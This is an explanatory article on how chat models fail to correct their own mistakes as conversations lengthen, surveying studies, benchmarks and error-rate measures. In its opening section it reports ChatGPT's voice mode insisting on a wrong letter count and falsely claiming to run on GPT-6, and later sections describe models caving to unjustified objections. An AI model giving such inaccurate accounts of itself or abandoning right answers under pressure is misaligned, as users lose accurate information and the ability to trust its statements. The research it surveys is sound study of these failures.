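# Self-correction in long conversations with chat models

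## How a chat model meets its own earlier mistakes

A language model self-corrects when it revises something it stated earlier, whether or not anyone asked it to. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this unreliably. They sometimes give a wrong answer, build later answers on it, and admit the error only when the user objects. Researchers have studied self-correction since about 2023, mostly in exchanges of a few messages. More recently, they have begun to ask whether it gets worse as a conversation grows, and which part of that growth is responsible.

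On 13 September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk posted a video in which he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen", which has four. Landymore (2026) describes the exchange in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. ChatGPT answered three, spelled the word out letter by letter, and gave three again. Husk objected several times. At one point ChatGPT replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it said "No, it's still three."

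The voice mode's answers to Husk had also included a false claim that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later said the answers came from an older voice model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a hard question to a stronger one but didn't in the video, so the video doesn't show what the best models can do. When Husk asked why a user's objection wouldn't trigger the handover, the employee called that a "good point".

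Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question when it came out in July, and it answered "two", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*. The model was wrong both times but gave different numbers, so it didn't always answer three. Within the September conversation, though, it kept answering three despite every objection. Two clips prove little, and OpenAI may have changed the model between them. Still, they fit a pattern that needs explaining, in which a model could easily have given a different answer but is hard to talk out of the one it gave.

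### What the model reads before each reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next in a sequence, adds one, and repeats. Chat works the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used software library for running models, the software turns the list of messages into one token sequence, often with control tokens that mark which parts came from the user and which from the model. Only these role labels, along with style and content, identify a sentence as the model's own.

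The model rereads this sequence, the transcript, for each reply. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* explains that the input at each turn is the whole previous history plus the new user message, and that the output then becomes part of the next input. The context window is the limit on all this text, including the reply in progress. In Anthropic's recent large models, it holds up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

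Suppose a model's first reply gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the correct year is 1937. The user then asks how old the bridge was when a certain storm hit. The model's input now contains the original question, its own reply with the wrong year, and the new question. Nothing marks the wrong year as less reliable than the true statements around it. If the model calculates the age from 1932, its third reply will start from a transcript with two false statements that agree with each other. To correct the year, the model would have to contradict the transcript when the user has asked about something else.

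Some products also remove evidence that might have helped the model notice its mistake. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before the visible reply. Anthropic keeps this reasoning in the transcript by default for its recent larger models, but strips it for older ones and for the small Haiku models. A model whose reasoning has been stripped rereads its conclusion without the doubts it may have written down earlier. Doubts can also be lost when a conversation nears the context window's limit, because the application may ask the model to summarize the conversation and then replace the history with the summary. Anthropic warns that this can drop details, and the model could easily carry a false claim into the summary as fact and leave out the hedge next to it.

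GPT-Live-1 fits this description less well than a text model does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a system that takes in audio continuously while it speaks, whereas older systems waited for a finished message. Its earlier output presumably still shapes its later output, but the user and the model don't take strict turns as they do in text chat.

### Noticing an error, saying so, and fixing it

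To fully correct a mistake, a model has to notice that its statement is wrong, say so, and supply the right answer. Each of these steps can fail without the others. In the bridge example, a model might switch to 1937 in its fifth reply without mentioning the change, which corrects the year but leaves the user with two conflicting dates. It might retract 1932 and admit that it doesn't know the true year, which is honest and still useful. Or it might apologize and give 1935, which is also wrong. The "seventeen" model failed at the first step, because it still counted three e's after spelling out the word with all four.

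Noticing a mistake seems to be the hardest part of correcting it. A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found wide agreement that models can improve an answer when given reliable feedback but struggle to produce such feedback on their own answers. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) gives the same account of the literature and distinguishes detecting that something is wrong from locating where the reasoning failed.

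Pointing out an error doesn't guarantee that the model will fix it either. *FoE* (2026) inserted text signalling a mistake into the working of reasoning models and classified the responses. When the mistake was in the model's first attempt at a solution, 67.1% of responses were true corrections, 32.4% were what the paper calls fake corrections, and 0.5% were refusals to correct. In later attempts within the same working, most responses were fake corrections or refusals.

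It also matters who starts the correction. If the user writes "are you sure?" and the model then changes 1932 to 1937, the correction is prompted. If the model breaks off in its third reply to withdraw the year it gave in the first, the correction is spontaneous. A user who objects has already done much of the noticing, so a good record of prompted correction doesn't tell anyone whether the model would have found the error alone. (An objection can also push a model off a right answer.)

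*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback. The term blurs the difference between prompted and unprompted correction, because the experimenter still asks the model to review its answer, though without indicating whether the answer is right. Such experiments measure prompted correction, under a very mild prompt.

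### From the 2023 result to reasoning models

Earlier work had reported large gains from asking models to check their own answers, around seven points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Huang and colleagues found that some of these experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so a right answer could never be changed to a wrong one. When they removed that help and had each model review and revise its answer for up to two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. They concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

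GPT-4 initially answered 191 of the 200 sampled questions correctly, which left only nine wrong answers to repair. Zhang (2026) points out in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that when a model's initial accuracy is high, spoiling even a small share of its right answers can cancel out the benefit of repairing a much larger share of its wrong ones. The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K in the first round with one phrasing, but only half a point with another. Some of the damage came from the request itself, which can read as a hint that something is wrong.

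The 2024 survey broadly upheld the negative result. Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which models corrected themselves on general tasks by prompting alone, once they set aside experiments that leaked the right answers or started from a needlessly weak first prompt. Self-correction did work on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after fine-tuning on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples.

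Reasoning models changed where correction happens, because they can catch their own mistakes, unprompted, before the visible reply. Mistakes caught there never enter the conversation as claims. In 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* presented o1 as a model that, through reinforcement learning, "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then described a training method. The developers rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and proper formatting, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. During training its working grew longer and came to include checks and fresh starts, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

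In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the answer already reached, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rechecking raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. The correction rate is low partly because many of the passages followed answers that were already right. If a model gets 80% right on the first try, a gain of three points equals about 15% of its errors. But the paper's training experiments also suggest that correction contributes little to the improvement, since training on working with more reflection taught models to be right the first time and barely improved their ability to recover from a wrong answer.

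d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million pieces of working for changes of strategy in midstream. They found them in about 6% of cases, usually alongside lower accuracy. When they forced the model to reconsider, and did so where its output showed high uncertainty, accuracy improved, by 8.41 points on one mathematics benchmark. Their models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to large ones. It does suggest that a model's own "wait" can be a poor guide to when a second look would pay.

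The 2023 conclusion no longer holds as a general rule, even for plain prompted review. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task and found that, pooled across models, review improved results on every benchmark. On logic puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to check, it removed about two thirds of the errors on average. On other tasks, corrections and new errors could cancel out. For example, on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains were smaller for the strongest model, which had fewer errors to fix.

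Zhang found the same unevenness across 29 open-weight models. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a yes-or-no reading test and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. How easily an answer can be checked, which Kamoi and colleagues singled out in 2024, still looks like the best single predictor of whether a second pass will help.

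### Tokens, turns and earlier claims

Most of these experiments use either one question, one answer and a request to check it, or a single stretch of reasoning. They don't show how well a model corrects itself forty messages into a conversation. By then the transcript contains more tokens, more turns and more claims by the model, and each of these could weaken self-correction for a different reason.

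If someone pastes in a 300-page contract and asks one question, the context holds a huge number of tokens after a single turn, but no earlier claims by the model. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot". If context rot is the cause, a false sentence far back in the transcript goes uncorrected because the model makes poor use of distant text, whoever wrote it.

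A conversation can have many turns but little text. Forty one-line messages of pub-quiz trivia come to perhaps a thousand tokens. Here the trouble would come from splitting the work into separate tasks. The user sets a new task in each message and never asks about the old answers, so a model that does what the latest message requests is never prompted to recheck them.

Claims can accumulate within one turn. A single long essay may contain sixty factual statements, some of which depend on others. If the harm comes from earlier claims, it arises because the model treats them as settled and writes more text to match. Withdrawing the first claim then means also withdrawing whatever the model has since based on it.

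In ordinary use all of this rises together. Say that a typical question takes 100 tokens and a typical answer 400. After thirty exchanges the transcript holds 15,000 tokens in 60 turns, and four fifths of the text is the model's own. A researcher who finds fewer corrections at the thirtieth exchange than at the second has found a decline with length and has not yet found its cause. (The later questions may simply be harder, too.)

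The right remedy depends on the cause. Cutting the transcript down to a summary would help if the problem is the number of tokens, but not if it is a false claim that the summary repeats. Putting a whole problem into one message reduces the number of turns but may not reduce the number of tokens. A reset, which means asking the same question in a new conversation, removes the old tokens, turns and claims all at once, so a researcher can't tell from a right answer which of them did the harm. The right answer may also be luck, since the same model can answer "two" in one conversation and "three" in another.

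## How willingness to self-correct is measured

To test self-correction, researchers have to get a wrong answer into the transcript and then give the model a chance to take it back. They do this in several ways, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Test designs

In the simplest test, a model continues its reply after a wrong answer, and researchers check whether it retracts the answer unasked, for example by writing "Actually, that's wrong". Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, built such a test from questions like "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They collected each model's wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, and asked the model separately where Clinton was born. They kept only the answers that the model contradicted in these checks, so ignorance couldn't explain a failure to retract. Three models with 7 to 8 billion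 parameters retracted only between 1.5% and 26% of these answers. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B ended its reply right after the answer about 74% of the time, which left no room for a retraction. But Qwen2.5-7B almost never stopped there, and it retracted less often than Llama.

In a challenge test, the user objects to the model's reply. For example, if the model answers 1932 and the user writes "I think that's wrong", the model might switch to 1937, apologize and offer 1935, or stand by 1932. Researchers also have to challenge right answers, because otherwise a model that always backs down would get full marks.

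Another way to produce errors is to give the model a task in pieces. Suppose the user is thinking of a bridge and gives one clue per message. The first clue is that it opened in 1937, and the model guesses the Golden Gate Bridge. The second is that it crosses a river, so the model should drop its guess, because the Golden Gate is a strait. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, did this with videos, giving 18 models between two and seven clues that together picked out one object or moment. For comparison, they put all the clues in one message, either as a paragraph or as a list. The models kept 97.0% of their paragraph accuracy with the list, and 75.2% with one clue per message. So breaking up the text lowers accuracy only slightly, and most of the loss comes from spreading the clues over a conversation.

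Several objects may still fit after one clue, so a wrong guess at that point isn't quite a mistake. Suresh and colleagues therefore picked out cases where a new clue ruled out a guess that had fitted every earlier clue. In these cases, GPT-5.4, run without reasoning, repeated the refuted guess 14.7% of the time, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B repeated it 65.0% of the time.

Researchers can control exactly which error a model faces by planting it in the transcript. For example, they insert the false statement "The bridge opened in 1932" as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks how old the bridge was when the storm hit. They can place the same statement two messages back or two hundred, which makes planted errors useful for studying the effect of conversation length.

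Branching means saving a conversation and continuing it several times with different messages. After the reply "1932", one copy continues with "Please answer again" and another with "I think that's wrong". Any difference between the copies must come from that last message, or from chance if the model picks its words partly at random. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, removed this randomness by having the model always choose the most likely token. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 81 wrong. When the user asked it to answer again and change only if sure, it corrected none of the 81 and lost 5 of its 119 right answers. When the user wrote "I think that's wrong", it corrected 12 and lost 71. The first branch is a control that shows how many answers change when the user merely asks again.

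### Five rates from 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Researchers then make two copies of each conversation. In one copy the model continues its own reply, and in the other the user objects.

| First answer | Number | Retracted while continuing | Kept after objection | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a new wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 2 | 45 | – | 15 |
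| Wrong | 40 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 10 |

Retraction recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts. The invented model retracted 8 of its 40 wrong answers, so its recall is 20%. Retraction precision is the share of retractions that are justified. The model retracted ten answers in total and eight of them were wrong, so its precision is 80%. Yang and Jia's models had a precision of 77% to 99%, so most of their retractions were justified, and their main failing was leaving wrong answers unretracted. Precision also depends on what share of the original answers were wrong. If the invented model had started with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and retracted each kind at the same rate as before, it would have made three unjustified retractions and two justified ones, for a precision of 40%.

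The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after the objection, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The cave rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, here 15 of 60, or 25%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 57% even though the correction rate is higher than the cave rate, because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones.

The next-turn revision rate is the share of wrong answers that the model abandons in its next reply, whatever it says instead. Here that is 22 of 40, or 55%, nearly twice the correction rate. A model with a high revision rate and a low correction rate is mostly replacing one wrong answer with another. In Suresh and colleagues' video test, the revision rate was 61.5% after a model had made a wrong guess once and 23.5% after it had done so four or more times in a row. Hard questions also produce more of the long runs, which may explain some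 of the difference.

Papers don't always use the same denominator. Some report changes as a share of all answers, which would turn the hypothetical model's 30% and 25% into 12% and 15%. The model would then appear to do more harm than good, instead of the reverse.

### Choices that change the result

Planted errors can be more misleading than a model's usual history. When Suresh and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with one consistent wrong answer, Qwen3-VL-8B's final accuracy fell from 44.6% to 15.7%. GPT-4.1's fell only from 48.2% to 46.0%. A real history in this task mixes wrong guesses with right ones and changes of mind, so the larger drop exaggerates the usual harm. In other tests a planted error may be easier to correct than an own error, because it can concern something the model knows well. Own errors cluster where a model is weak, and each model makes different ones, so a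 comparison of correction rates across models is partly a comparison of different questions. (Some researchers also compare a model's correction of its own errors with its correction of other people's, which gives a "blind-spot" ratio.)

Tests also differ in how they produce the user's messages. In the video test, the clues arrive in a fixed order whatever the model replies, so every model receives the same messages. But a scripted user may repeat an objection that the model has already accepted. *SPINE* (2026), a test of how models hold up under pressure, generates each challenge in response to the model's latest reply. This is closer to a real argument, but no two models face exactly the same challenges, and the simulated user may accidentally give a hint.

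A limit on reply length can make a model appear to correct itself when it hasn't. Tran at first allowed Qwen3-8B only 64 tokens, and 40 wrong answers seemed to turn right when the user just asked again. The limit had cut replies off in the middle of the model's reasoning, and Tran withdrew the result. In the video test, most models could write up to 1,000 tokens, but o3 and Grok-4.3 could write up to 16,384 and reasoned before answering. Those two also lost the least when the clues came one at a time. The test can't show how much of that advantage came from the reasoning and how much from their being stronger models.

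The measured rate of self-correction depends on how replies are graded. Tran's main grader accepted any reply that contained the right answer. If the right painter is Edward Hopper, this rule gives credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". The problem is worst when the user has just suggested the right answer, because a model may repeat the suggestion while rejecting it. In one test, Tran took errors that Mistral-7B had kept after being asked once to answer again, and had the user state the right answer. The main grader counted 72% of these errors as corrected, while a language model that read the full replies counted 55%. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, explicitly gives no credit for a right answer that the model mentions only to rule it out.

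Language models aren't always reliable graders. In *MultiChallenge*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) found that model graders agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time when given just the raw conversation. Agreement rose to 93% when people had written a yes-or-no question for each test item, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test the graders more strictly. They show a grader two conversations, one with a flaw planted in a single turn, and give credit only if it picks the better conversation and names both the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A grader that picks the right conversation by luck will usually get the other answers wrong.

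### Detecting, locating and repairing

A low correction rate could mean that the model missed the error, located it in the wrong step, or failed to fix it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to separate these failures using three older models and 500 of the harder GSM8K math problems. Each model judged whether its own wrong solutions were correct, tried to fix them, and tried again with a hint about where the error was.

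| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Repaired without hint | Repaired with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it recognized. This is possible because a model that works through a problem again can reach the right answer without identifying its mistake. GPT-3.5 recognized more errors than it repaired, but its 82% detection rate is hard to interpret because Li scored detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. A proper detection score must also account for how often the model rejects correct solutions.

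The hints in this study came from each model's own guess about where it had gone wrong, and Li doesn't report how often the guesses were right. Wrong guesses could explain why the hints hurt two of the models. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all three, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with hints and five without. Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct, but the evidence is that DeepSeek repaired five errors out of 30, which is too few to establish this.

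In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a separate detector also pointed to the most suspicious passages. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) treats finding the error as the main obstacle, but GPT-4o-mini's small gain suggests that repair can be an obstacle too, though the detector's hints were only approximate.

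In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues found that models located their errors more reliably when they had written their reasoning as separate, complete steps. The researchers tested correction with and without an outside check that the answer was wrong. With the check, the model doesn't have to detect that it made an error, so the test measures only its ability to locate and repair the error.

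*TuringSpace* divides self-correction into smaller steps. For each failed attempt, its graders identify the wrong belief that caused the failure and check whether the model doubted it, worked out the right alternative, gave up the belief, and ended with the correct one. A model can work out the right answer and still fail by going back to the wrong belief.

### What existing benchmarks score

Most conversation benchmarks don't measure whether a model recovers from its own errors. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) surveys a group of them and finds that they mainly test whether a reply meets the current request. Those that test whether a model changes its answer often count any change as a failure. The conversation lengths below follow each benchmark's own count, in which one turn is usually a user message and its reply.

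*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a task called self-correction, in which the user rightly objects to a faulty reply in the conversation history. In a companion task, the user wrongly objects to a good reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 8.45 out of 10 on the first task but 4.97 on the second, so its apparent skill at correction was partly a readiness to give in. Every model received the same histories, so the errors were planted, and the conversations average about three turns.

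*MultiChallenge* tests models in conversations of up to ten turns. Its "self-coherence" category rewards a model for staying consistent with its earlier replies when the user contradicts them. In one example, the model has explained that an e-reader must be registered after it connects to Wi-Fi, and the user later assumes that the only step left is choosing a book. A model that never revised its earlier replies would do well in this category. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) applies the category to speech, with 452 recorded conversations of three to eight turns.

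*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, in which the user pushes back over five turns. Its main score, Turn of Flip, measures how long the model holds its position, and a second score counts how often it switches sides. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the user never gives a good reason to change, so the benchmark can't reward a justified change of mind.

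MT-Consistency, from *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), starts only from right answers and challenges them with up to eight different messages. Its score gives some credit for recovering after a lapse, but it reflects early firmness more than recovery because the weight of a right reply is multiplied by a constant below one half at every round. With a constant of 0.4, the first four rounds are worth 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. A model that is wrong in the first round and right in the next three gets 0.624, while one that is right in the first round and then stays wrong gets 1.

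| Benchmark | Does it score recovery from the model's error? | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench-101 (Bai and colleagues) | Yes, from planted errors after an objection | About 3 |
| MultiChallenge (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues) | No, it rewards consistency | Up to 10 |
| SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues) | No, it rewards holding a position | 5 |
| MT-Consistency (Li and colleagues) | Only after the user has shaken a right answer | Up to 8 follow-ups |
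| *SPINE* | No, it measures giving way to pressure | Up to 25 |
| Video clues (Suresh and colleagues) | Yes, as new clues arrive | 2 to 7 |

*TurnFlow* (2026) measures recovery by reset, which puts the whole request from a failed conversation into one message. This rescued 81.2% of failures in tasks with many constraints to track, but only 1.6% where the user had changed goals midway. The low figure may partly reflect the method, since only 3 of 22 goal-change conversations that models had originally passed still passed after the same reset.

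The closest thing to a test of whether correction varies with conversation length comes from medicine. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the same patient cases into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns. They asked for a diagnosis at the start, told the models to wait until they had enough evidence, and compared the first answer with the last. They report changes as a share of all cases, but their figures can also be used to calculate a correction rate, the share of wrong first answers that ended up right. On the largest set, with 600 cases, 19.3% of first answers were wrong in the four-turn version and 16.7% of all cases went from wrong to right, which gives a correction rate of about 87%. At 8, 12 and 16 turns, the rate is 86%, 87% and 85%.

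The rate varies more on the four smaller sets, each of which has fewer than thirty wrong first answers at any length, and on three of them it is lower at 16 turns than at 4. The steady rate on the large set is evidence against a simple decline with the number of turns. But we can infer little from it about context length, because splitting a case more finely adds turns without adding medical evidence. New facts about the patient also keep arriving, which gives the model a reason to reconsider that it wouldn't have if nothing new followed the mistake.

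## What happens to wrong answers as turns accumulate

In most research on errors over several turns, the model receives a task in pieces. It often guesses before it has all the facts, and the later messages show whether it gives up a wrong guess.

### Splitting a request into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues built the best-known version of this test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, with at most one new fact in each. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting has made a reasonable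 guess, but it then has to abandon that answer.

The researchers split 600 requests into separate facts. The requests were for Python functions, database queries, software commands, solutions to grade-school math problems, table captions, and summaries of sets of about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and phrasing it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the model under test gave the right answer or when the facts ran out, so a model could often try several times. With 15 models and ten runs of each request, the researchers collected more than 200,000 conversations.

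Every model did worse on average when the request came in pieces, with scores a mean of 39% lower than when it came whole. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the request explains little of the loss. Rewording can matter more in systems that search for documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) attributes part of the loss in those systems to rewording, which changes what the search finds.

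Across the ten runs per request, the score in a model's best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So models could usually still do the task when the request came in pieces, but success depended on how a particular conversation went. Turning off the deliberate randomness in word choice cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it got the whole request at once, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 when the request came in pieces, even with the simulated user's randomness off too. Some tiny variation remains in practice, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

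Laban and colleagues split 31 requests into two to eight pieces and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with just two. Splitting the requests further made no major difference.

In one translation task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when the user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, over five turns, as when they received it all at once. A new sentence rarely changes the right translation of an earlier one, so the models had little to correct. This suggests that problems start when a later message changes the answer to an earlier one.

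### Answering too early

On the Python and math tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that an early answer contains assumptions about facts the user hasn't given yet, and that the model fails to remove those assumptions later.

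On three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, a model's first attempt was about as long as an answer written from the whole request, and each further attempt was longer. Even the Python functions that ended up correct were 27% longer than correct ones written from the whole request. The models seem to have added to their old code when they should have replaced it.

The difference between early and late answers is only a correlation, though. Nobody controlled when the models answered, and they may have answered early more often on problems they would have failed anyway. Another possible cause is that models neglect what the user said in the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, but only 8% to documents from the second or third. To measure how much harm early answers do, researchers have to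 change only those answers.

### Video clues, one at a time

Suresh and colleagues did this in their video test. They also kept the wording and order of the clues fixed, which Laban's simulated user did not. The model keeps 24 frames of the video in its context throughout, so it can check a guess against them before every reply. The test has 10,023 questions about 6,822 videos. Some videos are computer-generated scenes of colliding objects, and others show real people filmed indoors. A typical question asks which object the user is thinking of, and a typical clue is that it collides with something blue.

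Average accuracy fell from 50.0% with the clues in a list to 39.3% with one clue per message, a drop from 97.0% to 75.2% of paragraph accuracy. All 18 models lost accuracy in conversation, and the losses ranged from 6.3% of paragraph accuracy for o3 to 42.0% for the open model InternVL3.5-8B. The average loss was about the same on real and computer-generated videos.

Laban and colleagues tested the same version of o3, which kept only 64.1% of its score in their experiment, compared with 94.3% on the videos. The two reasoning models they tested did no better than the others, so o3's good result on the videos doesn't mean that reasoning protects models in general. The gap may arise because an answer in the video test is just an object or a time, which is easy to replace, while a wrong assumption can affect many lines of a program.

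Models committed to an answer early here too. In the seven-clue conversations about colliding objects, 87.2% of first replies named a specific object or time, although the first clue fitted several possible answers. The models did use the later clues, and their accuracy rose from 40.0% after the first clue to 53.2% after the last. But 29.5% of final replies contradicted something the user had already said, and in 16.4% of conversations the final reply repeated the wrong answer from the turn before.

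When a new clue refuted a guess, the 14 open-weight models repeated the guess between 29.0% and 65.0% of the time. The four commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, o3 and Grok-4.3) did so between 14.7% and 29.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated its guess least often, but it moved to an answer that fitted all the clues in only 53.8% of cases. In another 31.5%, it gave up the old guess without finding one that fitted.

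As in Laban's test, splitting the clues across just two messages caused much of the drop in accuracy. On a subset of 3,218 questions, GPT-4.1 scored 56.5% when the clues came in one paragraph, 47.1% when they came in two messages, and 46.9% with one clue per message. For the five open models in this comparison, the two-message version caused about 40% to 65% of the drop seen with one clue per message.

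### Does repeating a wrong answer make it harder to drop?

In the video test, the model revised its answer on the next turn 61.5% of the time after one wrong answer, 44.4% after two in a row, 32.9% after three and 23.5% after four or more. Each repetition seems to make the model less likely to revise its mistake.

The same pattern can appear even if no error gets harder to revise. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 easy to revise and 50 hard. At every turn, it has an 80% chance of revising each easy one and a 20% chance of revising each hard one.

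| Times the model has given the wrong answer | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Revised in the next reply | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 of 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 of 50 | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 1.6 + 6.4 = 8 of 34 | 23.5% |

The overall correction rate falls by more than half because models correct the easy errors first. By the third turn, nearly all the remaining errors are hard, and the rate is approaching 20%, where it will stay.

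A mixture like this comes close to the study's figures. If 65% of errors had an 80% chance of revision per turn and 35% had a 27% chance, the first three revision rates would be about 61%, 45% and 33%. The rate for longer runs would be about 28%, a little above the 23.5% in the study, and a small group of errors even less likely to be revised could account for the difference. The streaks are therefore consistent with repetition entrenching an error, but they don't prove it. Each new clue should make a wrong answer easier to reject, which might be expected to raise the revision rate, so something is outweighing that effect.

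Suresh and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by counting only questions that the same model had answered correctly from the paragraph. On these, final accuracy was 75.3% when the model had given no wrong answers earlier in the conversation and 34.6% when it had given four or more. This filter removes questions that the model could not answer in any form. But a question that the model gets right half the time will often pass the filter by luck, so the remaining questions still differ in difficulty.

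### Changing what the model said earlier

A better test is to change the model's earlier replies in a finished conversation and have the model answer the last message again. The question and the clues stay the same, so any systematic difference must come from the replies. Suresh and colleagues did this with six models on the 3,218 questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Replies replaced by "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Filler, then full request | One paragraph |
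|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 26.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

In the first four versions, the user's last message also asks for the model's best answer given everything the user has said. That request alone raised accuracy by about 2 to 7 points, so the scores in the first column are higher than in the ordinary test.

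Deleting the replies helped all six models. The shorter context can't be the main reason, because video frames fill most of it and the replies make up only about 1% of the tokens in the open models. Deletion also moves the remaining text to earlier positions, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers masked the replies in the five open models, hiding them while everything else kept its original position. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points. (A later section covers the removal of replies as a remedy.)

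Masking only the first reply helped less than masking every reply, and it didn't help Kimi-VL-A3B at all. So the later replies also do harm, perhaps because they often repeat the first guess.

Four of the six models also improved when "Noted." replaced each reply. Kimi-VL-A3B did much worse, but only because it copied the pattern and gave "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of the questions. Planting the same wrong answer in every reply hurt all six models, GPT-4.1 the least.

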